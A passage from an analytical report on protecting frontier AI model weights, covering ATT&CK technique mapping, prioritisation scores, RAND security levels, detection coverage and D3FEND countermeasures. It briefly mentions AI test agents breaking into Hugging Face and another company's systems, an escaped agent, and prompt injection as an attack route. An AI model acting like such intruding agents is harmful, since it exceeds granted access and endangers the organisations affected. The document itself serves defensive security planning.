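NIST's method is closer to technique mapping than the SL5 draft is. NIST starts from its own list of attacks on machine learning, links those attacks to controls, and identifies which controls an organisation should already have. It then adapts the controls to each use. It assumes the organisation already meets NIST's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. That baseline may be reasonable for a company that screens job applications with AI,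 but it looks too low for protecting the weights of a leading model. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

| Subject | The Center's NIST list for T1530 | SL5 draft | NIST's January outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Out of scope | Shielded, windowless rooms | Voltage controls and environmental alarms |
| Hardware | No supply-chain controls | Chips with their own security features | Authentic components of known origin |
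| Personnel | Out of scope | Five levels of vetting | No additions to the assumed baseline |
| Preventing exfiltration | Boundary Protection only | SC-7(10), with a physical limit | SC-7(10), with added guidance |

Both overlays include SC-7(10), though NIST wrote its outline for companies that use predictive AI and Thiergart and colleagues wrote theirs for defence against governments. A developer that can't wait for NIST's fourth volume could reasonably adopt the control now, because its text in SP 800-53 already requires exfiltration tests at a frequency the organisation chooses.

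### Whether mapping is just paperwork

A sceptical security engineer might say that this work produces spreadsheets instead of better security. If a developer selects 30 techniques and each has about 32 controls, it has 960 links to maintain. At five minutes per link, one review takes 80 hours, and MITRE's release schedule means two reviews a year, or four weeks of work. The engineer could spend that time removing permissions that nobody needs, which would have done more for Hugging Face than any mapping. The mappings' publishers have acknowledged part of the problem. Jon Baker, then the Center's research director, called mappings "often error prone and difficult to maintain", according to the Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls*.

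The loose definition of "mitigates" adds to the problem. A team can check off all 32 items for T1530, and may well satisfy an auditor by doing so, while still leaving the training job's route open.

MITRE argues that its cloud mapping lets defenders move away from "checking boxes". However, MITRE is describing its own product, and a company could still use the mapping as a longer checklist.

A better reply is for the developer to read the 32 controls once, as suggestions, and maintain only the seven rows that have a requirement and a test. At seven rows per technique, 30 techniques would need at most 210 rows, and fewer in practice because one storage rule often serves several techniques. Each row should have a named owner who runs the test.

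Tests also catch mistakes that ticked boxes can hide, such as the excessive rights of Hugging Face's connector. If someone had tested whether the connector's credential from one cluster could read another cluster's secrets, the attempt would have succeeded and exposed the problem.

It is still worth recording beside each requirement which attack technique it addresses. When a researcher asks for an exception to the two-person rule because a deadline is close, the security team can look up which attack route the exception would open and whether another control still blocks it. Without that record, the team has to work this out again under pressure or grant the exception without checking.

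## Deciding which techniques matter most

The estimate of 210 rows was for a developer that had already cut its list to 30 techniques. Version 20 of Enterprise ATT&CK has 706 techniques and sub-techniques. If one engineer took two days to study each entry, choose a control and test it, the whole catalogue would take more than six years, and MITRE would release a dozen new versions in that time. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense makes the same point in its *Top ATT&CK Techniques* project, calling defence against every technique "simply not practical".

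A team therefore has to leave some techniques out. It can choose which to keep by how often attackers use a technique, which attackers use it, how many routes to the model weights pass through it, or whether the defender can do anything about it. These four criteria often lead to different choices.

### Four grounds for priority

Ranking techniques by how often they are reported is the fastest way to shorten the list. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) counted techniques in threat reports and found that 60 of the 594 in the catalogue accounted for 66.2% of all mentions, and 15 accounted for a third. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that a third of all techniques appeared in none of the 22 public sources of statistics it compared. These figures reflect only the attacks that somebody detected and published, and they cover every industry, so a technique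 that is common against hospitals may be rare against training clusters.

The second basis for ranking techniques is who uses them. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) found that at least 10% of the known adversaries used only 44 of the 188 techniques then in the catalogue. Each of the other 144 is used by only a few attackers, and deserves attention only if those attackers are interested in the developer.

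Some techniques matter because many attack paths pass through them. Researchers sometimes look for these by treating ATT&CK as a network of techniques and finding the best-connected ones, which tend to involve stolen credentials and valid accounts. However, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that a technique's connections reflect how people wrote the taxonomy and are weak evidence of how often adversaries use it.

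A map of the developer's own systems is more useful. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes how BloodHound, a tool that maps permissions in Microsoft's login system, counts the accounts and machines that can reach the start of each link towards a critical system. Suppose the invented developer has 200 research laptops, any of which can start a training job, and every job uses the same role to read the checkpoint store. All 200 laptops can then reach the flagship model's weights through that role. If the developer gives each job its own role and lets only six people change the flagship job, the number falls to six.

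The last criterion is whether the defender can act against the technique. CrowdStrike, a security company, notes that a defender can respond to stolen credentials at once by locking the account or resetting the password, but can act on attacker traffic hidden in ordinary encrypted web connections only if a proxy decrypts and inspects it. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) found 53 techniques that no control mitigated. One of them, decoding a hidden file after it arrives, appeared in the records of 26% of adversaries. A developer can't prevent computers from decoding files, so it would do better to block the attacker's steps before and after.

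### The Top ATT&CK Techniques method

The Center's method, published in 2022, combines three of these grounds into a score. Picus Security, whose testing product uses it, and the Center describe the parts as follows:

- Prevalence, *P*, is how often a technique appears in records of attacks, with an adjustment for how recently. Microsoft, a partner in the project, reports that the data covered 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021.
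- Choke point, *C*, is higher when threat reports show many different techniques directly before and after this one.
- Actionability, *A*, is higher when more published detections and mitigations exist for the technique.

Each part has its own calculation, and CrowdStrike adds that the three carry different weights. The simplest formula that fits these descriptions is a weighted sum, where *t* is the technique and each *w* is a weight:

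score(*t*) = *w*<sub>P</sub>*P*(*t*) + *w*<sub>C</sub>*C*(*t*) + *w*<sub>A</sub>*A*(*t*)

An online calculator lets defenders enter their operating systems, the controls they have and the kinds of activity they can monitor, and returns ten techniques to start with. The project also published a top ten for ransomware, based on 22 cases. It includes Data Encrypted for Impact and Inhibit System Recovery, which someone quietly copying model weights has no reason to use. It has no entry for stolen sessions or cloud storage, so an AI developer that relied on it would be badly prepared for weight theft, though well prepared for extortion.

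Actionability is the weakest part of the score, because it counts published defences regardless of which attack routes they block. Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) would score highly for actionability because of its long list of NIST controls, whether or not those controls help in the standard example.

The score also has no term for damage, which Microsoft hoped later work would add. *ISADM* (2025), a threat-modelling method, optionally multiplies each technique's frequency by its impact, so a rare technique with terrible consequences can rank near the top. For a developer, the same technique might lead to the theft of a flagship model or of a few hours of computing time.

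The Center for Threat-Informed Defense announced in February 2026 that it would renew the method, but its blog had not announced a release by early December. According to Sundar, the renewed method will measure prevalence from security companies' public threat reports, and actionability from ATT&CK version 18's detection strategies and the mitigations in Mappings Explorer. It won't produce a fixed list, and organisations will apply the results to their own threats and systems. The Center's outline doesn't mention choke points. A method built on version 18 can't score newer entries such as Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698). Even after an update, a new technique will have few reports and few mapped controls, so it will start near the bottom of the ranking however dangerous it is.

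### Scoring three techniques

A developer can make its own score from the grounds it cares about. Suppose it divides its likely attackers into states and criminals, with weights that add up to 1. For each technique it estimates a use rate, meaning the chance that an attacker of each kind would use the technique at some point in an attempt on the company. It then estimates the unprotected share, or the proportion of ways to carry out the technique that its controls would not stop. The score is:

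priority = (state weight × state use rate + criminal weight × criminal use rate) × unprotected share

All the inputs here are invented:

| Technique | State use rate | Criminal use rate | Unprotected share | Score at 0.6 state, 0.4 criminal | Score at 0.8 state, 0.2 criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts (T1078.004) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.228 |
| Escape to host (T1611) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.198 | 0.234 |
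| Dependency compromise (T1195.001) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.224 | 0.252 |

For cloud accounts, the first calculation is (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) × 0.3, or 0.72 × 0.3. Attackers use cloud accounts far more often than the other two techniques, but the developer has already dealt with most of that problem.

Escape to host overtakes cloud accounts when the state weight rises from 0.6 to 0.8, with the crossover at 0.75. Nobody at the company could confidently say whether the true weight is 0.7 or 0.8, but the order of work depends on it.

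The ranking is just as sensitive to the other inputs. With the original weights, raising the state use rate for escape to host from 0.3 to 0.35 lifts its score to 0.225 and moves it from last place to first. Raising the unprotected share for cloud accounts from 0.30 to 0.32 puts that technique first instead. A developer should treat these three scores as a tie. It should also recalculate any such table with each input raised and lowered by a plausible amount, and trust only the differences that remain.

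When techniques are tied, a team can compare how much a week of work would lower each score. If admission control cut the unprotected share for escape to host from 0.9 to 0.3, that technique's score would fall by 0.132 under the original weights. Halving the unprotected share for cloud accounts would lower its score by 0.108. Escape to host could therefore be the best technique to work on, even though it ranks last. For this reason, *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks mitigations directly. It values each by how likely it is to work, how strongly the attack paths support it and how many times it appears on them, then picks the best set that fits the budget.

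*Prioritization of the Detection Engineering Backlog* (Prager and Leidy, 2022), from the security consultancy SpecterOps, makes its first ranking without a formula. It puts known gaps in a company's defences first, then techniques from attacks on the company itself, then reports about attacks on others. It uses the Center's calculator to break ties within a group, but notes that MITRE never designed ATT&CK for numerical scoring.

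### Whether group profiles predict who will attack

The developer needs a basis for the weights it assigns to state and criminal attackers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the usual approach, in which defenders use ATT&CK's records of each group's techniques to simulate attacks by the groups that worry them most. This works if the developer knows which groups those are.

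There is some public evidence of state interest in AI developers, but not much. The clearest case in the incidents discussed so far is the SugarGh0st campaign of 2024, in which a group that OpenAI suspected of operating from China wrote to the company's staff. Other evidence concerns what states could do. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights cites a budget of at least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million. These figures show that a state could afford to attack an AI developer, but they aren't evidence that any state has chosen to.

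Criminals have mostly wanted things that AI companies have in common with other companies. The attackers who broke into Ray clusters used them to mine cryptocurrency, and TeamPCP's malware collected credentials from whoever installed LiteLLM. Neither case shows anyone setting out to steal a model, though a criminal who came across one might well sell it.

Several of the most relevant intruders would not have appeared in any profile. OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face, and a security start-up's agents entered Anthropic's business systems. RAND mentions one or arguably two irreversible leaks of a then-leading model, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both apparently began with people who had approved access.

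Attacks on other companies in the industry are also a poor guide to which techniques matter most. Prager and Leidy warn that an attacker's techniques aren't relevant to a company just because the victim was in the same industry, and that each company needs stricter criteria of its own. There are few leading AI developers, so even a complete record of attacks on them would be a small sample.

A profile of an attacker group is still useful once that group has shown interest in the developer. After the SugarGh0st emails, OpenAI had good reason to study that group's habits. Before any such contact, a weight of 0.6 for states is a guess, despite its apparent precision.

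### RAND's alternative

RAND starts with what an attacker can do. It defines five levels of "operational capacity", each of which includes all the abilities of the levels below:

| Level | Type of operation | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
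| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, about a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the operation categories OC1 to OC5. A developer at SL3 should be able to withstand an OC3 operation, whoever is behind it. The SL5 Standard builds on the highest level, SL5.

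RAND then lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to advance towards the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to bribing staff to military takeover. For each vector and each capacity level, RAND gives a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score estimates whether the most capable attacker at that level would be willing and able to carry out the vector in a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. Many attempts would raise the odds that one succeeds.

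The scores determine the security level at which each defence is introduced. If a vector scores above 1 for OC3 but not for OC1 or OC2, the measures against it first appear at SL3. RAND and its experts adjusted the results to allow for overlapping defences. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, which suggests that most of the others are within reach of a criminal group or an insider.

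### How far to trust the scores

The scores are expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies. The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and argued over them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. RAND describes each result as a "center of mass" of opinion. It rejected claims that an attack was infeasible when a real case contradicted them.

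The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and about OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human spies, and OC4 and OC5. They mostly agreed that nobody knew enough to judge AI-specific attacks. Their judgements are therefore least reliable for the most capable attackers, who are the main concern for a developer of leading models.

RAND's feasibility estimates are also getting old, and RAND warned in 2024 that feasibility could change. Its levels measure attackers' capacity in people, months and dollars, but a small group with AI agents as fast as those that entered Hugging Face may now be able to do things that RAND's experts associated with a much larger team.

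*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to training methods and design know-how. It lists 44 vectors and five "insight security levels". Because someone can reveal an insight in a brief conversation, its main defence is compartmentalisation, or limiting how many people and systems hold the complete idea. The report covers a different asset, so a developer still has to adjust the 2024 scores for weight theft.

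### Where the vectors and the techniques part ways

RAND considered using ATT&CK's structure and decided against it, because it wanted to concentrate on weight theft and to write for readers outside security. Some vectors nevertheless correspond closely to techniques. These matches are approximate:

| RAND vector | Closest ATT&CK entry |
|---|---|
| Exploitation of exposed credentials | Unsecured Credentials (T1552), then Valid Accounts (T1078) |
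| Code and infrastructure incorporated into the codebase | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001) |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), then Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), among others |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days (flaws unknown to the supplier) | The same entries as for patched flaws |
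| Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | None for the copies themselves; taking one might be Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) |
| Model extraction | None close; ATLAS is a better place to look |
| Side-channel attacks, such as reading a computer's radio emissions | None close |
| Bribes, extortion and candidate placement | None close |

The two rows on software flaws show why the lists differ. ATT&CK classifies what the attacker does, and exploiting an old flaw looks much like exploiting a new one, so a count of T1190 incidents includes both. RAND separates them because they require different abilities. A developer can stop attacks on old flaws by updating promptly, but defending against attacks on new ones requires isolation that holds even when the software fails.

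Physical access and human intelligence account for 12 of RAND's 38 vectors, and ATT&CK contains little about most of them. A developer that ranks only ATT&CK techniques would leave nearly a third of RAND's list unranked.

### Choosing a level, then an order

The argument for planning by capability is that it requires less foresight from the developer. A limit on outbound data works the same way against a state, a criminal or a test agent that has escaped. Planning by capability also accounts for attackers nobody has written about. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears of the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they know about.

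Attacker capability can also be a misleading guide. RAND puts disgruntled employees at the same level as crime syndicates, though employees already have access and syndicates rely on money. Estimates based on cost also understate what states can do. A browser exploit might cost $500,000 to develop, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for very little.

The more serious problem is that a developer can't tell from a capability level what to do first. A company aiming for SL5 could spend a year designing shielded rooms while every job on its cluster still shared one access role.

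I would use the level to decide what the developer can't leave out, and the scores to decide what comes first. Intruders well below OC5 have used all of the worked example's three techniques. The agents at Hugging Face used cloud credentials and took control of a node from a container, and TeamPCP compromised a dependency. The developer shouldn't drop any of the three because someone changed a weight from 0.8 to 0.6. If the scores are tied, the developer can start with admission control, which might take a week, and leave the package mirror until the following month.

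## What it means to cover a technique

After a team has ranked the techniques, it needs a way to tell when it has dealt with one. Many teams use a heatmap, a copy of the ATT&CK matrix in which a green cell means "covered". The share of green cells is easy to report to managers. But "covered" has at least five meanings, and a team that settles for the weakest can turn most of the matrix green by importing other people's detection rules (standing searches of the logs that raise an alert when an entry matches).

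### Five meanings of "covered"

For Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) at the checkpoint store, "covered" could mean any of these:

| Meaning | What the team would need to show |
|---|---|
| The store collects the data | A log of every read, with the program that made it |
| A rule exists | A rule labelled T1530, switched on |
| The rule fires on one procedure | An alert when a tester reads a dummy checkpoint in one known way |
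| The rule fires on most procedures | Alerts for most of the known ways |
| Someone responds in time | A person who stops the copying before much has left |

A team can collect data and write a detection rule and still detect nothing. The training organisation SANS describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs don't contain. An alert can also fire without anyone responding, as happened at Hugging Face.

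How fast defenders must respond depends on what the attacker is taking. Under the 1 MB per second cap, a response after two hours limits the loss to 7.2 GB of weights, but it comes far too late to prevent the theft of a signing key.

Suppose the developer adds a stolen session and a hijacked backup program to the three procedures already described for T1530, which makes five:

1. Read the checkpoint from a store left open to the public.
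2. Use a stolen key from outside the company.
3. Use a researcher's stolen session from a notebook on the cluster.
4. Take over the backup program, which can read everything.
5. Take over the training job that wrote the checkpoint.

The developer's only rule alerts when someone reads a file without logging in. The heatmap shows T1530 in green even though this rule catches the first procedure but misses the other four, including the hijacked training job in the standard example.

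MITRE's research centre now has a measure of how fully a team covers a technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an "implementation". For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task in Windows from the command line, through PowerShell or by editing the registry. An implementation is broader than a procedure, because two procedures may differ only in a file name or a tool. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the team's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8. Feffer scores the quality of the detections separately, by how well they distinguish attacks from normal activity and how hard they are to evade.

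The Center has released a calculator for working out these scores from a team's rules. Its detailed log mappings cover Sysmon and Windows Security events, so it will help more with Windows laptops than with a Linux training cluster or a cloud store. For the checkpoint store, the developer has to list the procedures itself, and any procedure it leaves out won't lower the score.

Partial coverage also compounds. Suppose 90% of machines send their logs, a detection rule fires on 60% of the attempts those logs record, and someone responds in time to 70% of the alerts. The developer would then stop about 38% of attempts (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7).

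### A gap analysis of the invented developer

A gap analysis scores these meanings separately for each system. It has four steps:

1. Choose the techniques, starting from the top of the developer's own ranking.
2. List the data sources on each system, and check that each log contains the fields a rule would need. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* recommends measuring how much of a behaviour appears in the logs before measuring how much of it the rules detect. Otherwise a team can't distinguish a weak rule from a missing log.
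3. Score the data, the rule, the procedures caught and the response, using tests for the last two.
4. Record a decision and the team that owns it.

Each cell below gives the four scores in that order. All the entries are invented.

| Technique | Laptop | Cluster | Checkpoint store | Decision and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Most / yes / 2 of 4 / yes | No / no / 0 of 4 / no | Not applicable | Cluster team switches on the control-plane audit log |
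| Application Access Token (T1550.001) | Yes / no / 0 of 3 / no | Yes / yes / 1 of 3 / no | Partly / yes / 0 of 3 / no | Storage team adds the requesting machine to the read log |
| Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | Not applicable | Yes / no / 0 of 5 / no | Yes / yes / 1 of 5 / yes | Storage team writes a rule for reads by unlisted programs |

Of the seven applicable combinations of technique and system in the table, only four have a rule. Three of those rules caught something in tests, and two of the resulting alerts got a timely response. No rule caught more than half of the known procedures. A heatmap would still show all three techniques in green, because each has a rule on at least one system.

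The cluster's audit log should come first, since no rule can detect stolen credentials there without it. At the checkpoint store, the token rule caught nothing because the log doesn't record which machine used the token. Rewriting the rule wouldn't help until the storage team adds that field to the log.

The developer can also decide to leave a gap. Any use of a stolen token appears in the logs of the system that accepts it, so the team might decide not to write a token rule for laptops. It should record that decision so that next year's reviewer doesn't mistake the gap for an oversight. The team should also check the "not applicable" cells occasionally, because they are correct only if laptops cannot reach the store and nobody has saved a password beside a checkpoint.

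### How security products use the labels

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of ATT&CK coverage in security products. It uses rules from October 2022, and compares 2,251 from the commercial products Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK. It also examines 2,195 rules from Sigma, a public collection with contributors from many organisations.

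Each commercial product had at least one rule for 48% to 55% of the techniques, and Sigma had one for 79%. The vendors rated many of these rules as low or medium risk, and analysts are less likely to investigate the alerts such rules produce. Counting only high-risk rules cut Splunk's coverage from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues judged that 21 of these had no effective detection method. Another 13 targeted systems other than the laptops and servers these products monitor. Nine, including Steal Application Access Token (T1528), depended on the customer's own services. An AI developer should expect to write rules of this last kind itself, since no vendor knows which of the developer's jobs may read which checkpoint.

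The products also labelled the same threats differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a single technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. Some of these differences may arise because the rules detect different parts of an attack. But Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a Windows network tool, which Elastic labelled as command and control and Splunk as exfiltration. Depending on the product, an analyst might therefore conclude that the attacker was controlling the machine or stealing data.

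A MITRE employee told the researchers that varied labels might be a good thing. That is reasonable if labels are meant to help an analyst understand an alert, but varied labels make coverage percentages hard to compare. A company could buy a second product to fill a gap and get a rule for behaviour it already detects under a different label. Even so, a risk assessment company told the researchers that its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

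### Measurements since then

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) found in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that Sigma's rules covered 329 techniques in April 2026, but 84 of them had only one rule. Nobody checks whether a rule's technique label matches what the rule detects. For example, one rule for failed attempts to reach a Windows service manager was labelled Application Window Discovery, which is a different behaviour.

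Rules also become narrower over time while their cells stay green. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, for example to ignore a backup program that behaves like an attacker. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 additions of exclusions and 304 removals over nine years. They estimate that about 87% of exclusions are still in force after three years, and found that an exclusion was no less likely to last when its rule was the only one for a technique. A developer that imports the rules also imports exclusions for software it may never have used, so it should read the exclusions before relying on a rule to protect the checkpoint store.

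Exclusions are often sensible, because a rule that constantly raises false alarms is of little use. But people add them to solve an immediate problem, and nobody is responsible for removing them later.

The security systems that companies run may cover fewer techniques than the products they buy. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports on a 2025 analysis of more than 13,000 rules from hundreds of these systems. CardinalOps, which did the analysis, is a security vendor with an interest in finding gaps, and the 79% figure has the same weakness as any other count of labels.

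People agree about labels more often when they work from shared instructions. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two researchers labelled sentences from 83 incident reports. Their average agreement was 0.68 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was below 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.67, for two researchers who judged whether existing labels were correct. Both results concern threat reports and may not apply to detection rules.

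Virkud and colleagues suggested labelling rules automatically to make them more consistent. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) tests this with language models on 360 Splunk rules. It uses Splunk's own labels as the correct answers, so a model could score perfectly and still label rules differently from Elastic.

MITRE's research centre has also worked on this problem. Virkud worked on its maturity model, and Sundar listed the meaning of "coverage" among the centre's research questions for 2026. Feffer's calculator followed in September.

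### When a theft looks like ordinary work

The rule for reads by unlisted programs would raise the checkpoint store's score to three procedures out of five. The two it misses use the backup program and the training job, which are both supposed to read checkpoints. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique "ambiguous" if its visible traces don't show whether the intent is malicious. Such cases are common. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security operations centre where 49% of alerts correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason, and only 0.01% came from true attacks.

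A large checkpoint copy can be hard to identify as theft. When a training job copies its checkpoint to another machine in the cluster, the storage log could look the same whether the job is restarting after a crash, a researcher has moved it to newer chips, or an intruder is collecting the weights.

Feffer and colleagues suggest three kinds of context that can help. Peripheral context comes from outside, such as a warning that a group is targeting AI developers. Chain-level context is what happened before and after, such as a change to the job's code just before the copy. Technique-level context concerns the act itself, and they divide it into who, what, when and where. For the checkpoint copy, the answers might look like this:

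| Question | Suggests routine work | Suggests theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The job's usual team started it | Its owner logged in from an unfamiliar device |
| What | It copied everything needed to resume training | It copied only the finished weights |
| When | The copy followed a crash or a planned move | There was no crash or planned move |
| Where | The copy went to the job's assigned machines | The copy went to a machine that has never held a checkpoint |

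None of these answers is conclusive. For example, a job that tests a model also needs only the finished weights. The developer therefore has to combine signals. Direct correlation raises an alert only when every event in a dependent sequence occurs, which suits a known tool or campaign. Loose correlation raises one when a certain number of different warning signs appear for the same user or system. Feffer and colleagues found that rules requiring a strict order were often not worth using.

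Suppose the cluster makes 1,000 legitimate checkpoint copies a day and suffers one theft a year. A rule that flags 1% of legitimate copies and 90% of thefts produces 3,650 false alarms a year, so about one alert in 4,000 is real. If the developer requires two independent signals before alerting, each with those error rates, the false alarms fall to about 37 a year and roughly one alert in 46 is real, but the chance of catching the theft falls from 90% to 81%.

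The signals are unlikely to be fully independent, though. A deadline may lead researchers to log in from home and move jobs without warning, triggering both signals at once. The developer should measure how often the signals occur together in normal work before relying on the lower number.

Covering a technique also requires logs with enough information to answer the four questions. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) looks for the smallest useful set of logs and ranks the candidates by six qualities, including their level of detail and how quickly they arrive. For checkpoint copies, that set might be the store's read log, the scheduler's record of each job and its code, and a network log of destinations. A read log that arrives a day late could still help with a theft that takes 11.6 days, but not with one that takes 17 minutes.

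Some thefts will still look routine, especially those by employees with proper access. Against a hijacked training job, the cap on outbound data and two-person approval of code changes may protect the developer more than another detection rule would. The gap table should record that the developer relies on prevention there, so that nobody assumes a rule detects the remaining procedures.

### Threat-informed defence as a programme

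A gap table goes out of date as attackers, software and rules change. A company can keep it current through a programme of threat-informed defence, in which it repeatedly studies attackers, improves its defences and tests them. After the LiteLLM compromise, for instance, a threat analyst could identify the techniques involved, engineers could add a delay to the package mirror, and testers could check whether a harmless new package gets through before the delay ends. The test results would help the company decide what to work on next.

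In April 2024, the Center released a way to score such programmes, called Measure, Maximize, Mature Threat-Informed Defense (M3TID), which it replaced with INFORM in January 2026. *From Insight to Impact* (Cunningham and Valenzuela, 2026) describes M3TID as a spreadsheet that gave its components equal weight. INFORM is an online questionnaire that awards more points for practices that matter more, such as tracking attackers' behaviour instead of short-lived indicators. It recommends improvements by comparing their defensive value with the effort they require.

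Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Measure Threat Informed Defense* gives the weights for the overall score, in which each part is the percentage of available points earned:

score = 0.35 × threat intelligence + 0.40 × defensive measures + 0.25 × testing

Two different developers can get the same overall score. One that earns 80% for intelligence, 75% for defensive measures and 20% for testing scores 63% overall, and so does one that earns 40%, 60% and 100%. The first developer knows a lot about attackers but rarely checks whether its defences work, so its managers need to see the separate scores.

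The questions in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defensive Measures* are mostly about practices, such as whether a company keeps logs for at least 90 days, tunes the rules it imports and quickly turns new intelligence into detections. These are good habits, but the questions about detection rules don't cover whether any rule fires. A developer could earn full points on those questions with a rule that catches one procedure in five. Ninety days of logs may also be too little for an AI developer. By the end of a theft that takes 116 days, the developer could have lost the logs from the first 26.

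INFORM can show a company which part of its programme is weakest and, if the company answers the questions consistently, whether it has improved. Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because each company assesses itself and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense encourages companies to adjust the formula. The score also doesn't estimate the chance that an attacker will reach the weights. The Center calls the model a "hypothesis" and plans to revise it as it gets evidence from the model's use. Until then, a developer's board should see the INFORM score next to test results for the techniques that lead to the checkpoint store.

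## Catalogues of countermeasures and deception

Once a gap table shows a developer where it lacks a defence, two MITRE catalogues can help it find one. D3FEND lists defensive techniques and links them to attacks. Engage helps defenders plan deception, such as planting fake files. Deception is useful when theft looks like routine work, because few people have a routine reason to open a fake file.

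### How D3FEND links a defence to an attack

*Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* describes how Kaloroumakis and Smith built D3FEND from the bottom up. Their team reviewed more than 500 security patents and worked out how each invention operated. The kind of data an invention examined was a good guide to how it worked, so they organised the links around "digital artifacts", which are digital objects that an attacker or defender interacts with, such as files, credentials and sessions. According to ServiceNow's *MITRE DEFEND Framework*, the catalogue now has more than 200 techniques under seven tactics, including Harden, Detect, Isolate, Deceive and Evict.

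D3FEND records what each attack does to an object and, separately, what each defence does to it. For example, MITRE records that the attack technique Valid Accounts (T1078) "uses" a user account and that the defence Agent Authentication "strengthens" one. Software then infers from the two records that the defence is relevant to the attack, without anyone entering that link by hand.

A developer can reason the same way about the stolen session in the standard example. The attack is Steal Web Session Cookie (T1539) and the object is the cookie, so the developer looks for defences that replace, imitate or check it:

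| Candidate defence | What it does | Effect on the stolen session |
|---|---|---|
| Credential Rotation | Replaces credentials on a schedule or after an incident | Helps only if the server also ends the session |
| Decoy Session Token | Puts a fake token where a thief might find it | Exposes a thief who tries the fake, but doesn't protect the real one |
| Device-bound session | Checks for a secret key on the researcher's laptop | Makes a copy useless on another device |

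The first two are D3FEND entries, and the third is the token binding discussed earlier. Each has a drawback. MITRE's *Credential Rotation* warns that careless rotation can interrupt services. MITRE's *Decoy Session Token* notes that real tokens are short-lived, so the defender has to keep updating the fake ones. If real tokens last an hour, each decoy needs 8,760 replacements a year, which is practical only with automation.

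An inferred link shows only that an attack and a defence involve the same kind of object. Agent Authentication may strengthen an account, but a thief with a live session is already past the login. In a hand-made mapping, such as those for NIST SP 800-53, a person has judged that a control helps. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1539 Steal Web Session Cookie* links the theft to IAM-14, Strong Authentication, citing multi-factor authentication as part of the reason. A reader can dispute that reason, since stolen cookies can bypass some forms of multi-factor authentication. MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* also offers hand-made mappings to SP 800-53 and to ATT&CK's mitigations, so a team using the site should check which kind of link it is reading.

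Inferred links are easier to extend, because one accurate description of a new defence can connect it to many attacks. But they also require someone to have described the attack. For example, ATLAS has its own entry for stealing session cookies from AI services (AML.T0113), but as of August 2026, MITRE had not assigned it an artifact in D3FEND. D3FEND therefore inferred no defences against this theft, although several exist.

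MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* (2026) lists 1.6.0, released on 31 August, as the current version of the catalogue's contents. This version uses version 19 of ATT&CK and the June 2026 version of ATLAS. By the end of November, MITRE had not listed an update of D3FEND to ATT&CK version 20. D3FEND also covers attacks on phones, industrial control systems and spacecraft. It leaves out staff training, which doesn't act directly on a digital object.

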